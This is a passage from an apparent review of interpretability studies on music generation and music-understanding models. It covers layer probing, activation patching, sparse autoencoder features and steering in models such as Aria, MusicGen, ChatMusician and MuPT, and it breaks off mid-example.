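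The top-ranked layer also helps to show how much of each gap is due to chance. As in SynTheory, chance errors inflate the oracle layer's score. The top-ranked layer is chosen without the task's labels, so its score isn't inflated in this way, and its average gap includes all of the oracle's inflation. That inflation is therefore at most about 0.9 points in generators and 0.6 in masked models, or slightly more if choosing the measure retrospectively made the gaps too small. Chance can explain only a little of the 6.3 points that generators lose at the final layer, but it could explain more than half of the one point that masked models lose at the middle layer. For the average task in masked models, half depth may be about as good as any other single choice.

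On chord recognition and beat tracking, a small convolutional network that combined all the layers beat the oracle layer by 2.7 to 4.4 points on average, and an attention-based combination beat it by 1.7 to 3.3. Kanatas and colleagues take this as a sign that the relevant information is spread across the network's layers. But some of the gain may come from the combining networks having more capacity than the usual probe. On tasks with fewer than 1,000 training clips, the same methods fell at least 5.6 points short of the oracle layer.

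## Symbolic models: mode, key and cadences in Aria, ChatMusician and MuPT

Symbolic generators start from notes, so a probe for harmony does not depend on how well the network identifies pitches from sound. Silberschein and colleagues used Bach's chorales, short hymn settings for four voices, to study harmony in the piano model Aria. They trained probes on every layer and also changed Aria's activations to test whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

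### One lowered note

The study focuses on cadences in which the V chord leads to the home chord, I. In C major, V is a G major chord (G–B–D) and I is a C major chord (C–E–G). The B is a semitone below C and leads strongly towards it.

Silberschein and colleagues cut each chorale off at the end of the V chord and made a copy with the chord's middle note lowered by a semitone. In the C major example, G–B–D becomes G–B♭–D, which turns the major chord into a minor one. No other note changes. Aria then continues both versions. There were 184 pairs of prompts from major-key chorales and 91 from minor-key chorales. With three continuations per prompt, this gave 552 and 273 pairs of continuations.

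In the major-key chorales, 87.5 per cent of the continuations went to the home chord when V was intact and 51.4 per cent when it was minor. Many of the others went to vi, which is A minor in C major. In the minor-key chorales, about 60 per cent of the original continuations went to the minor home chord, and the edit also reduced that share substantially. Changing a single note therefore has a large effect, although about half of the major-key continuations still reach the home chord without the leading B.

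Aria may have memorised some of the original cadences. EleutherAI's *aria medium*, the non-profit research group's release page for the model, warns that Aria has memorised some popular classical pieces. Memorisation would explain a correct ending after the original prompt, but it cannot easily explain why the ending changes consistently after a chord that Bach did not write.

### The number of layers

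The main probe results refer to layers 8, 9 and 15, which are hard to interpret without knowing the total number of layers. Bradshaw and colleagues started from the one-billion-parameter configuration of Meta's language model LLaMA 3.2, which has 16 layers according to the model list in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026). They shortened the vectors from 2,048 numbers to 1,536 and simplified the attention and normalisation, but they list no change in the number of layers.

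A later adaptation of Aria makes it possible to check this. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAJEPPA*, froze Aria's weights and trained small additions to two matrices in each layer's attention. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 512. One of the original matrices turns 1,536 numbers into 4,608 and the other turns 1,536 into 1,536, so each layer gains

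512 × (1,536 + 4,608) + 512 × (1,536 + 1,536) ≈ 4.72 million weights.

Zhou and colleagues give a total of about 75 million, 16 times that number. Silberschein and colleagues number Aria's layers from 0 to 15, so layer 15 is the final layer.

### Mode before key

Silberschein and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mode or key of a whole chorale from the vector at the last token of a bar. They used the dataset's existing train-test split, with 3,176 bars in the training set.

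Accuracy for mode starts near 50 per cent, climbs from about layer 4, peaks at 82.1 per cent around layers 8 and 9, and then declines slightly. Layers 8 and 9 are the ninth and tenth of 16, at relative depths of 0.56 and 0.63. Accuracy for key stays low through the middle layers, rises sharply from about layer 10 and reaches 65.5 per cent at layer 15, the last layer.

In Aria, probes predict mode slightly better from layers just past the middle than from the final layer, but they predict key best from the final layer and poorly from the middle layer. Both results use the same chorales and type of probe, so even within one network, whether middle layers do better than the last depends on the musical property being probed. The late rise for key resembles the late tonal peaks in the audio generators, but without a drop at the end.

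One possible reason is that Aria computes scores for the next note directly from its final vector. After the last token of a bar, the next token usually gives the pitch of a new note. In C major, the scores should be high for notes such as C, E and G and low for notes such as F♯. A linear probe can add up the directions in the final vector that produce these scores, and so recover the key from the notes with high scores. MusicGen uses its final vector to compute scores for audio codes, which do not correspond to single pitches.

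### Key signatures and home notes

Silberschein and colleagues then merged the 18 keys in two ways and trained new probes. C major and A minor are relative keys, which share a key signature, and therefore the same basic set of seven notes, but have different home notes. C major and C minor are parallel keys, which share a home note but have different basic sets of notes.

| What the probe predicts | Classes | Chance if equally common | Best accuracy |
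|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2 | 50% | 82.1% |
| Key | 18 | 5.6% | 65.5% |
| Key signature (relative keys merged) | 9 | 11.1% | 83.4% |
| Home note (parallel keys merged) | 12 | 8.3% | 65.3% |

Merging classes makes a task easier, because confusing two merged keys no longer counts as an error. For key signatures, accuracy rises by 17.9 percentage points, while chance accuracy rises by only 5.5. More than half of the key probe's errors therefore seem to be confusions between relative keys. The study's full table of errors shows the same pattern, with F major mistaken for D minor and B♭ major for G minor.

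The comparison between the two groupings is uneven. Grouping the eighteen keys by signature gives nine classes, in which every key has a partner, but grouping them by home note gives twelve classes and leaves six keys without a partner, because only six home notes occur in both modes. Merging parallel keys could therefore remove fewer errors. Even so, it removed practically none, which supports the conclusion that Aria separates parallel keys more clearly than relative ones.

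The scores also suggest a different account of what emerges late. A key is fully determined by its signature and its mode. If the errors in the two were independent, a probe that combined them would be right in

0.834 × 0.821 ≈ 68 per cent

of bars, close to the 65.5 per cent that the key probe achieved. A linear probe can combine them simply by adding a score for the signature to a score for the mode. Around layer 8, mode is already near its best and key is still poor, so the missing ingredient there must be the signature. Silberschein and colleagues describe the order as a hierarchy from a broad category (major or minor) to a specific tonal centre. On these numbers, the late arrival looks more like the set of notes in use, which is musically a simpler property than the home note.

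"Late" also describes only the last token of each bar. An earlier layer may well hold the key signature in readable form at other positions, or spread across all of them, and averaging over the bar might reveal it. The probes of Jukebox and MusicGen on SynTheory averaged over time, so their curves are not directly comparable with this one.

Three other features of the data affect the scores:

- **Unequal classes.** Two thirds of the cadence pairs come from major-key chorales. If the bars had the same proportions, always answering "major" would score 67 per cent, and the best mode probe would beat that by 15 points instead of 32. The true share is uncertain, because minor-key chorales often end on a major chord and such cadences did not qualify for the pairs.
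- **Labels for whole chorales.** Bach changes key within a chorale. A passage in A minor inside a C major chorale counts as C major, so a probe that recognises the passage correctly loses a point. This must account for some of the confusion between relative keys.
- **Few bars per key.** The key probe has 18 × 1,536 = 27,648 weights and an average of 176 training bars per key. This handicap is the same at every layer, so it cannot produce the rise after layer 10, but it could hide a weaker trace of the key in earlier layers.

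### Patching the last position

Silberschein and colleagues also used the prompt pairs for activation patching. They replaced the vector at the original prompt's last token with the one from the edited prompt, one layer at a time, and let Aria continue.

Scoring depends on the first note Aria generates after the swap. Suppose the original prompt leads to C major (C–E–G) and the edited one to A minor (A–C–E). An A counts as a success, because it belongs only to A minor, and a G counts as a failure. C and E belong to both chords, so the researchers leave those cases out. The score is the share of successes among the remaining cases.

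Many pairs cannot contribute to this score. Since 87.5 per cent of the original continuations and 51.4 per cent of the edited ones reach the home chord, at least

87.5 + 51.4 − 100 = 38.9 per cent

of the major-key pairs must reach it both times. If the scoring uses the chords that Aria generated, those 215 or so pairs contain no note that could distinguish the two outcomes.

Swapping the vector has little effect in layers 0 to 5. The effect begins around layer 6, the seventh of 16, and grows through the later layers. Silberschein and colleagues conclude that harmonic computation develops gradually from the middle layers onward.

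However, the design of the experiment fixes both ends of this curve. Aria represents each note with three tokens, the last of which gives its duration. The edit changes only a pitch, so the final token of the prompt is the same in both versions. The two vectors at that position are therefore identical before the first layer, and swapping them there has no effect. Only attention can carry the difference between B and B♭ to the last position.

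At the final layer, by contrast, the model computes the next token from that one vector, so replacing it gives exactly the predictions of the edited prompt. The effect therefore has to rise from zero to its full size across the layers of any transformer, for any change of pitch that affects the output. Because the residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, a larger effect at layer 12 does not mean that layer 12 itself does more of the harmonic processing.

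The experiment does measure where the rise begins. Up to layer 5, the information that matters for the first note has not yet reached the last position in a form that changes the outcome. Aria may already encode the chord as minor at the position of the B♭ or a later note in the chord. If researchers swapped the vectors at every position in layer 3, the rest of the run would match the run on the edited prompt completely, and the effect would be as large as at layer 15.

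Swapping the vector at the altered note, layer by layer, would distinguish between the two possibilities. The resulting curve should start high and fall as the information moves to later tokens. If it fell around layer 6, just as the other curve rises, the middle layers would mainly be moving information that earlier layers had already prepared. The agreement between the probes and the patching has the same limitation, because the probes use only the last token of a bar and the patching uses only the last token of the prompt.

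### Steering towards a key or a mode

The difference between a linear probe's weights for two classes gives a direction from one class to the other. Silberschein and colleagues used these directions for steering, as other researchers have done with MusicGen. At each chosen layer they added the vector

α · m · (w₁ − w₂) / |w₁ − w₂|,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the target class and the current one, and m is the average length of the vectors at that layer. A strength α of 0.1 thus adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation. They tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the strongest harmonic effect. All the test chorales were in major keys.

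| Direction | Layers | α | Where the cadences went (in C major) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81% to C major |
| Towards the relative minor key | 11–15 | 0.15 | 32% to A minor |
| Towards the parallel minor key | 11–15 | 0.10 | 57% to C minor |
| From major to minor mode | 5–10 | 0.25 | C major fell from 110 cases to 58, with the rest scattered |

Each of the two key directions leads to the home chord of its target key, C minor for one and A minor for the other. This is good evidence that the directions carry specific harmonic information, because a random disturbance of the same size would not be expected to favour the matching chord each time. The mode direction needed a larger push and produced no particular chord. It also worked best when the researchers applied it only to the last bar of the prompt, whereas the key directions worked best when applied at every position, including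 the new notes.

The steered music stayed mostly intact. At most 2.9 per cent of the continuations contained malformed notes. The Fréchet Music Distance, which compares the statistics of two collections of music, was 80 between the unsteered continuations and Bach's chorales. Steering raised it to 85 with the relative minor direction and 107 with the parallel minor direction. For comparison, the distance between Bach's chorales and his fugues is 196. Part of the rise to 107 is expected when major-key chorales end in minor.

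Probes decode mode from Aria more accurately than key (82.1 against 65.5 per cent), but steering by key has a much clearer effect. A property that is easier to decode therefore does not necessarily have more influence on the output. A researcher who chose the property and layer with the highest probe score would have picked mode at layer 8 or 9, and would have had little control over the cadence.

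This contrast is real but smaller than the accuracies suggest. Identifying one of two equally common modes takes one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, while identifying one of 18 equally common keys takes 4.2 bits. If errors are spread evenly, the mode probe's 82.1 per cent accuracy corresponds to about 0.3 bits and the key probe's 65.5 per cent to about 1.8, so the key probe provides far more information about the music despite making more errors.

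The mode direction also doesn't specify a minor key. A C major chorale can become "more minor" by moving to A minor, C minor, D minor or E minor, and the mode probe was trained on minor chorales in nine keys. Steering along this direction should therefore produce roughly this kind of scattered result even if Aria does use mode. Counting all minor chords together, before and after steering, would be a fairer test. Steering along a random direction with α = 0.25 would show how many of the 52 lost C major cadences are due to the disturbance alone.

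The two cases also differ in depth. The key directions are added in the last five layers, including the final one, where the addition shifts the scores for the next token almost directly. Steering there could simply raise the probability of E♭ and lower that of E. But Silberschein and colleagues also steered at layer 12 alone, and 76 of 118 cadences moved towards the parallel minor key, so the three layers after it must have passed on the change or used it.

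In the key experiments, decoding and steering do agree. The probes often confuse relative keys but seldom parallel ones, and steering to the parallel minor was more effective than steering to the relative minor. A single layer was enough for the parallel minor, while comparable shifts to the relative minor required the full range of layers. A probe's errors can therefore help predict which of two similar directions will steer better, even though its accuracy was a poor guide for choosing between mode and key.

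### A circuit for the last chord

Yu and Xia used a different method to study the same cadence. They removed connections from two models that read and write ABC notation, then checked whether each model still predicted the home chord. ChatMusician is a text model with seven billion parameters that was further trained on music, while MuPT has 190 million parameters and was trained only on music.

The test uses 963 sequences from the Nottingham collection of folk tunes, 882 in major keys and 81 in minor. Each sequence starts on the home chord, passes through other chords to V and returns to the home chord. One example in A major uses the chords A, B minor, E and A. The input stops just before the name of the last chord, and the model should continue with the letter A.

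For every prediction, Yu and Xia estimated how much each position contributes to each later position in each layer. If y is the vector at the receiving position and a is the part that attention brings from one earlier position, the contribution is

c = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − a‖),

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. They then rescaled the contributions to each position so that they add up to one. From these numbers, an algorithm assembles a circuit, the part of the network through which most of the relevant information should flow:

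1. Start at the last position and list every connection that leads into it, at all layers.
2. Add the strongest connection on the list to the circuit.
3. Put the connections that feed its source, from lower layers, on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every token in the input has joined the circuit.

To test the circuit, Yu and Xia set the attention weights of all its connections to zero and let the model predict the chord again. For comparison, they removed the same number of connections at random, five times per sequence.

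| | ChatMusician | MuPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cross-position connections in the circuit | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Correct predictions lost without the circuit | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| Sequences in which removing the circuit did more harm than random removal | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Average extra drop in the lead of the correct letter | 2.52 | 1.07 |

Random removal left the predictions almost unchanged. The last row of the table is based on the model's raw scores for the letters A to G, and gives the additional drop in the correct letter's lead over the highest-scoring wrong letter. Since probabilities depend on the exponential of these scores, 2.52 means that the odds of the correct letter against that wrong letter typically fall by a factor of about 12. For MuPT the factor is about 3.

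Removing connections tests whether the model's prediction depends on them, which a probe cannot show. The ABC text begins with a header that names the key, such as "K:A", and every chord symbol names its root, so a probe for key or root might score well simply because the network retains these letters.

The bass illustrates the difference between information being present and a model using it. Yu and Xia repeated the experiment with MuPT on 98 Bach chorales with chord symbols added. The bass often sings the root of the chord, so the root should be easy to read there. Yet removing the circuit's connections from bass notes did less harm than removing random connections. The chord symbols already supply the root, so MuPT seems not to need the bass line to find it.

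Removing random connections is a rather weak comparison for the circuit as a whole. The algorithm picks the strongest connections, and removing these may disrupt a prediction whatever information they carry. A stricter test would remove equally strong connections that serve some other prediction. Yu and Xia come closer to this when they remove the same number of connections from different groups within the circuit. In ChatMusician, removing connections inside a single chord symbol had the largest effect, an extra drop of 1.36, compared with 0.56 for connections between different chord symbols and almost none for those outside chord symbols. The effects in MuPT were smaller but followed the same order. Both models seem to assemble each chord within its own symbol first and then use the result.

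The circuit may also be copying a letter instead of following a harmonic progression, since the correct answer is always the home note, which appears in both the header and the first chord symbol. Putting a false key in the header, or ending the prompt on a chord that would normally lead to a different note, would help distinguish these explanations. Aria's input contains no key label, so its cadences cannot depend on copying one.

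## Sparse autoencoders on MusicGen: features found without labels

A probe can only find a property that someone has labelled. Wei and colleagues tested seven concepts of music theory, so their probes could not have shown that MusicGen also represents, for example, the sound of distorted guitars. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, searched MusicGen without choosing the concepts first. They trained sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary, and then worked out what each feature responded to.

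### The training objective and the top-k rule

The method assumes that a network stores each property as a direction in the activation vector, and that it can fit in more directions than the vector has numbers because only a few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For an activation vector x, its encoder computes the strength of every feature, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

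h = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Dh + c.

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. The standard objective is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ hᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Singh and colleagues set the number of active features directly instead. Their top-k rule keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. With k = 2, for example, the strengths (0.1, 2.0, 0, 0.7, 1.5) become (0, 2.0, 0, 0, 1.5).

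The sparse autoencoders allow at most k features to be active at each time step, with k set to 32 or 100. Their dictionaries are 4 or 32 times as long as the activation vector, so the bigger dictionary for the large MusicGen has 32 × 2,048 = 65,536 features.

### Which features survive the filter

Singh and colleagues ran about 160,000 clips, most about ten seconds long, through MusicGen without text prompts. They recorded activations from layers 2, 6, 12, 18 and 22 of the small model and layers 2, 12, 24, 36 and 46 of the large one. For each layer, they trained four autoencoders, combining two dictionary sizes with two values of k. The resulting 40 autoencoders have about 1.1 million features in total.

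The filter kept features that were active in 1 to 25 per cent of the validation tracks, counting a track if the feature was active at even one time step. Only 4,697 features (0.4 per cent) passed. Half of these came from a single autoencoder at layer 2 of the large model, and just 170 came from the small model.

The lower limit removes features with too few examples to interpret. The upper limit is meant to remove vague features, but it can also remove features that track common musical structure. Major chords occur in far more than a quarter of Western music, so a feature that responded perfectly to them would be removed.

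### Naming the features

To name a feature, Singh and colleagues took the ten clips that activated it most strongly. They used Google's Gemini model to generate a name from the clips, and existing classifiers to supply tags for genre, mood and instrument. CLAP, the network trained to match recordings with captions, then scored how well each name fitted the clips. Having people listen instead would have taken about 18 hours for one large autoencoder, even if only one per cent of its features needed names.

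The eight examples that Singh and colleagues named by hand include taiko drums, baroque harpsichord, hardstyle techno and rock guitar solos. Others have no standard name, such as a feature for wavering, bell-like sounds. None of the eight corresponds to a chord, key or cadence.

The search for features needs no labels, but naming them relies on networks trained on labels and captions. Harmonic features are hard to recognise this way because the classifiers' tags mainly describe style, mood and instruments, and CLAP's low score for key in the comparison by Kanatas and colleagues suggests that it captures harmony poorly. The results are therefore evidence that MusicGen represents instruments and styles, but provide little evidence about whether it represents harmony.

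For the human check, 80 participants each judged ten features. They heard three clips per feature, chose the best of several candidate names and rated their confidence. Confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' tags and 3.19 for Gemini's names. Participants might also find something in common among three random clips, so the same task with random clips would have provided a baseline.

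Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from language models with random weights often scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained ones. Singh and colleagues did not run an untrained MusicGen as a baseline. Some of their features could also come from the codec, since Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, linked autoencoder features to pitch, loudness and timbre in codecs including EnCodec, which MusicGen uses.

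### How the features change with depth

The table covers the large model with the bigger dictionary. Singh and colleagues tested steering only at the three deepest of the five layers.

| Layer | Relative depth | Features kept, k = 32 | Features kept, k = 100 | Steering worked, k = 32 | Steering worked, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 30 | 2,344 | – | – |
| 12 | 0.25 | 117 | 222 | – | – |
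| 24 | 0.50 | 149 | 412 | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| 36 | 0.75 | 135 | 131 | 28.9% | 35.1% |
| 46 | 0.96 | 71 | 177 | 22.5% | 15.3% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that early layers largely produce more features, though not necessarily more interpretable ones. But which layer produces the most features depends on k. With k = 100, layer 2 has by far the most, but with k = 32 it has the fewest and the middle layer has the most. The count therefore depends as much on the autoencoder and the filter as on MusicGen.

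In the large model, CLAP scores for the match between names and clips improve with depth. Singh and colleagues see a parallel with Ma, Li and Xia's finding that probes identify pitch and chord roots better from deeper layers. The two results may be largely unrelated, because CLAP scores mostly reflect how clear the genre or instrument is. A few pairs of features suggest that later layers refine earlier ones. For instance, a feature for droning folk wind instruments at layer 12 shares five of its top ten clips with one for Eastern European folk wind music at layer 36. But such pairs are rare, and Singh and colleagues selected them from a very large number of combinations.

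They also trained a small network to predict which of the five layers a feature came from. It was right 50 per cent of the time for the large model and 41 per cent for the small one. They take this as a sign that larger models divide the work between layers more sharply. But 62 per cent of the large model's features come from layer 2, as do 40 per cent of the small model's. Unless they balanced the classes, which they do not mention, always answering "layer 2" would have done better for the large model and about as well for the small one.

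To steer MusicGen, Singh and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations while the model generated music from the prompt "Simple melody". They counted steering as successful if the result was closer to the feature's top clips, as measured by CLAP, than the unsteered version was. Steering worked least often at layer 46 for both values of k. With the results for both values combined, it worked for 32 per cent of features at layer 36 and 17 per cent at layer 46, a difference too large to be chance. One plausible reason is that only two layers follow layer 46 to turn the change into coherent music.

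These rates are hard to judge on their own, because an arbitrary change to the music would also sometimes bring it closer to the target. A listening test with ten participants did include a random direction of the same length for comparison. Participants matched the target to the version steered with the feature in 66 of 100 trials, and to the random-direction and unsteered versions in 17 each. The test drew only on the 50 features that had steered best, so it shows that some features can change the music audibly, but not how many can or at which depth.

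### Chords in a search designed for harmony

Sparse autoencoders can find harmony if the search is designed for it. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, studied MuQ and MusicFM, the two masked models whose best layers Zhou and colleagues had mapped. They trained three autoencoders together on copies of the same music one semitone apart, and made all three select the same feature numbers at each moment. If feature 7 responds to C major chords in the first autoencoder, feature 7 in the second should respond to C♯ major chords. The most similar direction in the first autoencoder is then its own feature for C♯ major, and repeating the step finds a feature for each of the twelve roots.

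Both models yielded rings of twelve features for major chords and for minor chords. MuQ also had a ring for the chord on the fourth note of the scale, such as F major in the key of C major. Linear probes could also detect the chords on the home note and the fifth note, though less well, but the autoencoder had no features for them. Lin and Xia suggest that the probes detected these two chords by combining other information, and that a property can be linearly readable without being a separate concept in the network.

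The network may lack the concept, but a missing feature is weak evidence of that. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much rarer than others, autoencoders with the top-k rule found 43 per cent of the true features and three other designs found only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

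### Predicting human ratings

Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, used one of Singh and colleagues' autoencoders for a different purpose. They fed the small MusicGen clips that people had already rated, and tried to predict the ratings from three signals:

- **Features:** the strengths of 4,096 autoencoder features at layer 12, the middle layer.
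- **Loss:** how improbable MusicGen found the audio code that actually came next, ℓₜ = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).
- **Entropy:** how uncertain MusicGen was before that code, Hₜ = −Σ p(k) log p(k), summed over all possible codes k.

Suppose MusicGen gives one code a probability of 97 per cent and three others 1 per cent each. The entropy is only 0.17, but if one of the three unlikely codes comes next, the loss is 4.6. Li and colleagues found that clips with more of these cases, where entropy is low but loss is high, had slightly lower ratings (a correlation of −0.18).

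For each signal, they trained a small convolutional network to predict a rating from 1 to 5. Correlations with the human ratings on held-out clips were as follows:

| Ratings collection | Features, layer 12 | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicEval | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| SongEval | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| AIME | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Music Arena | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| MusicPref | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

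The inputs are very unequal in the first four rows, where the middle layer appears to do better than the output. At each time step, the features supply 4,096 numbers, while loss and entropy, which are computed from MusicGen's predictions, supply four each, one per codebook. MusicGen's full output is 4 × 2,048 probabilities, and loss and entropy each reduce every set of 2,048 to a single number. The network that reads the features also has far more weights to train.

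The main comparison includes only layer 12 of the small model, so it cannot show whether that layer is better than layer 6, layer 22 or the final layer. Training the same network on an equally large set of features from each layer would show how performance varies by layer.

The layer-12 features may also be less like musical concepts than Singh and colleagues' examples suggest. At that layer and dictionary size, no feature passed their filter for either value of k. Li and colleagues analysed 270 test clips and got a usable correlation for only 365 of the 4,096 features, probably because most of the others were never active. If 32 of those 365 are active at each step, the average feature is active about 9 per cent of the time, and many must be active in almost every clip.

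### Whether MusicGen "understands" quality

Li and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. Their results show that a separate network, which learns what people like, can predict ratings from MusicGen's activations. MusicGen itself is never given ratings and does not produce them. On MusicEval, a clip's average loss alone had a correlation of −0.02 with the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.55 once a network had learned from the ratings which patterns in the loss curve to look for.

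Predicting ratings also doesn't require a model that can generate music. *MuQ-Eval* (Zhu, Chen and Li, 2026) trained a small network on the frozen activations of MuQ, which is not a generator, and reached a correlation of 0.83 on MusicEval. It split the data differently, so the result does not prove that MuQ is better than MusicGen, but it gives no sign that the ability to generate music helps.

Some of the predictive power may come from recognising which generator made a clip. MusicEval contains clips from 31 models, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MusicEval*, report that quality is fairly consistent within each system but varies notably between systems. Li and colleagues stratified their splits by generator, so the prediction network had probably heard other clips from the generators in the test set. A predictor that knew only each generator's average rating would reach a correlation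 of

r = √(share of the variation in ratings that lies between generators),

which is 0.79 if that share is 62 per cent. Testing on generators absent from training would show how much of the result depends on this shortcut.

The features seem to reflect sound quality more than composition. Li and colleagues ranked them by how their contribution to the predicted rating varied with the human ratings, and asked a professional music producer to describe the sounds that activated them most. The features linked to high ratings responded to classical strings, folk guitar and ambient pads. Some of those linked to low ratings responded to high-frequency noise, harsh percussion and, in two cases, the tokens that mark the end of a sequence or the delay between codebooks. Because the ranking depends on the trained prediction network, it shows which features that network used to predict ratings, but not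 whether MusicGen uses them to make better music. Steering MusicGen towards these features and asking listeners to rate the results could test that.

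## Steering MusicGen: do the layers that probes pick control the music?

Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen with directions from sparse autoencoders. Others have steered it with probe weights, as Silberschein and colleagues did with Aria. Many of these methods use probe scores to choose which layers to steer, on the assumption that a property is easiest to change where it is easiest to read.

### From probe weights to a direction

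A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes the score w · h + b and answers yes if the score is positive. Steering adds the probe's weights, scaled to length one and multiplied by a strength α:

h̃ = h + α · w / |w|.

The probe's score at that layer rises by exactly α|w|, regardless of what the later layers do with the new vector. A higher score right after the addition is therefore not evidence that the music has changed.

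Suppose a layer represents each clip with only two numbers. The first is the clip's loudness, plus 2 if the clip is fast. The second is the loudness alone. At loudness 3, a slow clip has the vector (3, 3) and a fast clip has (5, 3). If loudness varies a lot, neither number alone separates fast clips from slow ones. Their difference always does, so a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −1 makes no mistakes.

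Steering the slow clip with α = √2 adds (1, −1) and gives (4, 2). The probe now classifies the clip as fast, but (4, 2) is the vector of a fast clip with loudness 2, so steering has also made the music quieter. The alternative is to steer with the average fast vector minus the average slow one. If both groups are equally loud on average, this difference is (2, 0), and adding it to the slow clip's vector gives (5, 3), a fast clip of unchanged loudness. However, (2, 0) would make a poor probe, because it uses only the first number, which mixes tempo with loudness.

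The best direction for reading a property can therefore differ from the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports this pattern in language models. In all six of its main comparisons, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference between averages than the directions that probed best were.

### Single attention heads

Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads*, probed individual attention heads instead of whole layers. The large MusicGen has 48 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,536. Each head outputs 64 numbers per time step. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads and adds the result to the residual stream. Koo and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last time step.

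For instruments, they used recordings with a separate track for each part to compare a three-second mix with the same kind of mix minus one instrument. When identifying every part in a mix, the best heads of the large model were right 95.1 per cent of the time for drums, 92.8 for vocals and 91.7 for bass. They also repeated the four tasks from the 2021 study of Jukebox, three of which appear here.

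| Source | Numbers per clip | Genre | Key | Emotional intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, MusicGen small | 64 | 66.2 | 46.6 | 64.2 |
| Best head, MusicGen large | 64 | 71.0 | 58.5 | 69.1 |
| Best head, MusicGen melody | 64 | 65.2 | 62.1 | 64.7 |
| Jukebox, layer 36 | 4,800 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 72.1 |

For key, the best head of the large model barely beats the 56.5 that Castellon and colleagues got from plain chroma features. The melody version does better, probably because it was trained with a chromagram as an extra input.

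Only a few of the 1,536 attention heads detect key well, and heads in the same layer often differ widely. For emotion, most heads in the early layers do about equally well, particularly in layer 7, but the best single head is in layer 27. The best layer for emotion therefore depends on whether one looks at typical heads or the best one.

*SMITIN* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) uses such probes to add an instrument to MusicGen's output. For each head it replaces the output z with

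z̃ = z + α · g · σ · θ,

where θ holds the probe's weights, σ is the typical spread of activations along θ, and g is a weight for the head:

g = [(accuracy − lowest accuracy) / (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy)]³.

If accuracies ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, a head with 70 per cent accuracy would get 0.5³, or about 0.13. The method steers at every fifth time step and pauses once the probes on the 16 most accurate heads detect the instrument.

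In the main test, MusicGen continued three-second clips that lacked drums, bass, guitar or piano. Success is the share of time steps at which the monitoring probes detect the missing instrument, averaged here over the four instruments. The Fréchet distance measures how far the generated music is from real music, so lower is better.

| Method | Success | Fréchet distance | Similarity to the opening clip |
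|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.4% | 0.319 | 0.916 |
| Text prompt ("add" plus the instrument) | 12.8% | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| Constant steering of the 64 best heads | 49.9% | 0.420 | 0.896 |
| SMITIN | 23.3% | 0.336 | 0.913 |

Koo and colleagues use the same kind of probe to find the steering direction, weight each head, decide when to stop and score the result. Because this could overestimate success, they compared the probe scores with those of four outside instrument recognisers. The average correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. The correlation with human listeners was 0.58, about the same as for the outside recognisers. This is good evidence that the probes track audible instruments in general, but weaker evidence that they score steered clips accurately. The comparison pooled clips from all the methods, so the correlation could be high even if the probes overrated steered clips by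 a constant amount.

Koo and colleagues never steered one layer at a time, so their work does not show which layer is best for control. Their success rate rose from 13.8 per cent when they steered the 16 most accurate heads to 28.3 per cent with 256 heads and 54.1 per cent with 1,024. Heads with mediocre probes evidently help, although part of the gain must come from the larger total intervention. Steering the 16 least accurate heads would have shown how much choosing heads by probe accuracy matters.

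Two further results separate reading from control:

- Using the difference between averages instead of probe weights raised success from 23.3 to 27.8 per cent, at a slightly higher Fréchet distance.
- The probes detected drums and bass more accurately than guitar and piano, but steering in the opposite direction removed guitar and piano far more often. Guitar was absent from 80 per cent of time steps and piano from 78 per cent, against 9 per cent for drums and 5 per cent for bass. Without steering, bass was absent from 16 per cent, so the attempt to remove it backfired.

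### Recursive feature machines

*Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, by Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, obtains directions from nonlinear probes. A linear probe has one set of weights for all clips. With a nonlinear probe, the change that raises the score fastest, called the gradient, differs from clip to clip. The average gradient outer product combines the gradients g₁ to gₙ of n clips into one matrix:

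M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

The leading eigenvector of M is the direction to which the probe's score is most sensitive across the clips. If two clips have the gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), for example, then

M = ½ · [4 2; 2 1] + ½ · [4 −2; −2 1] = [4 0; 0 1],

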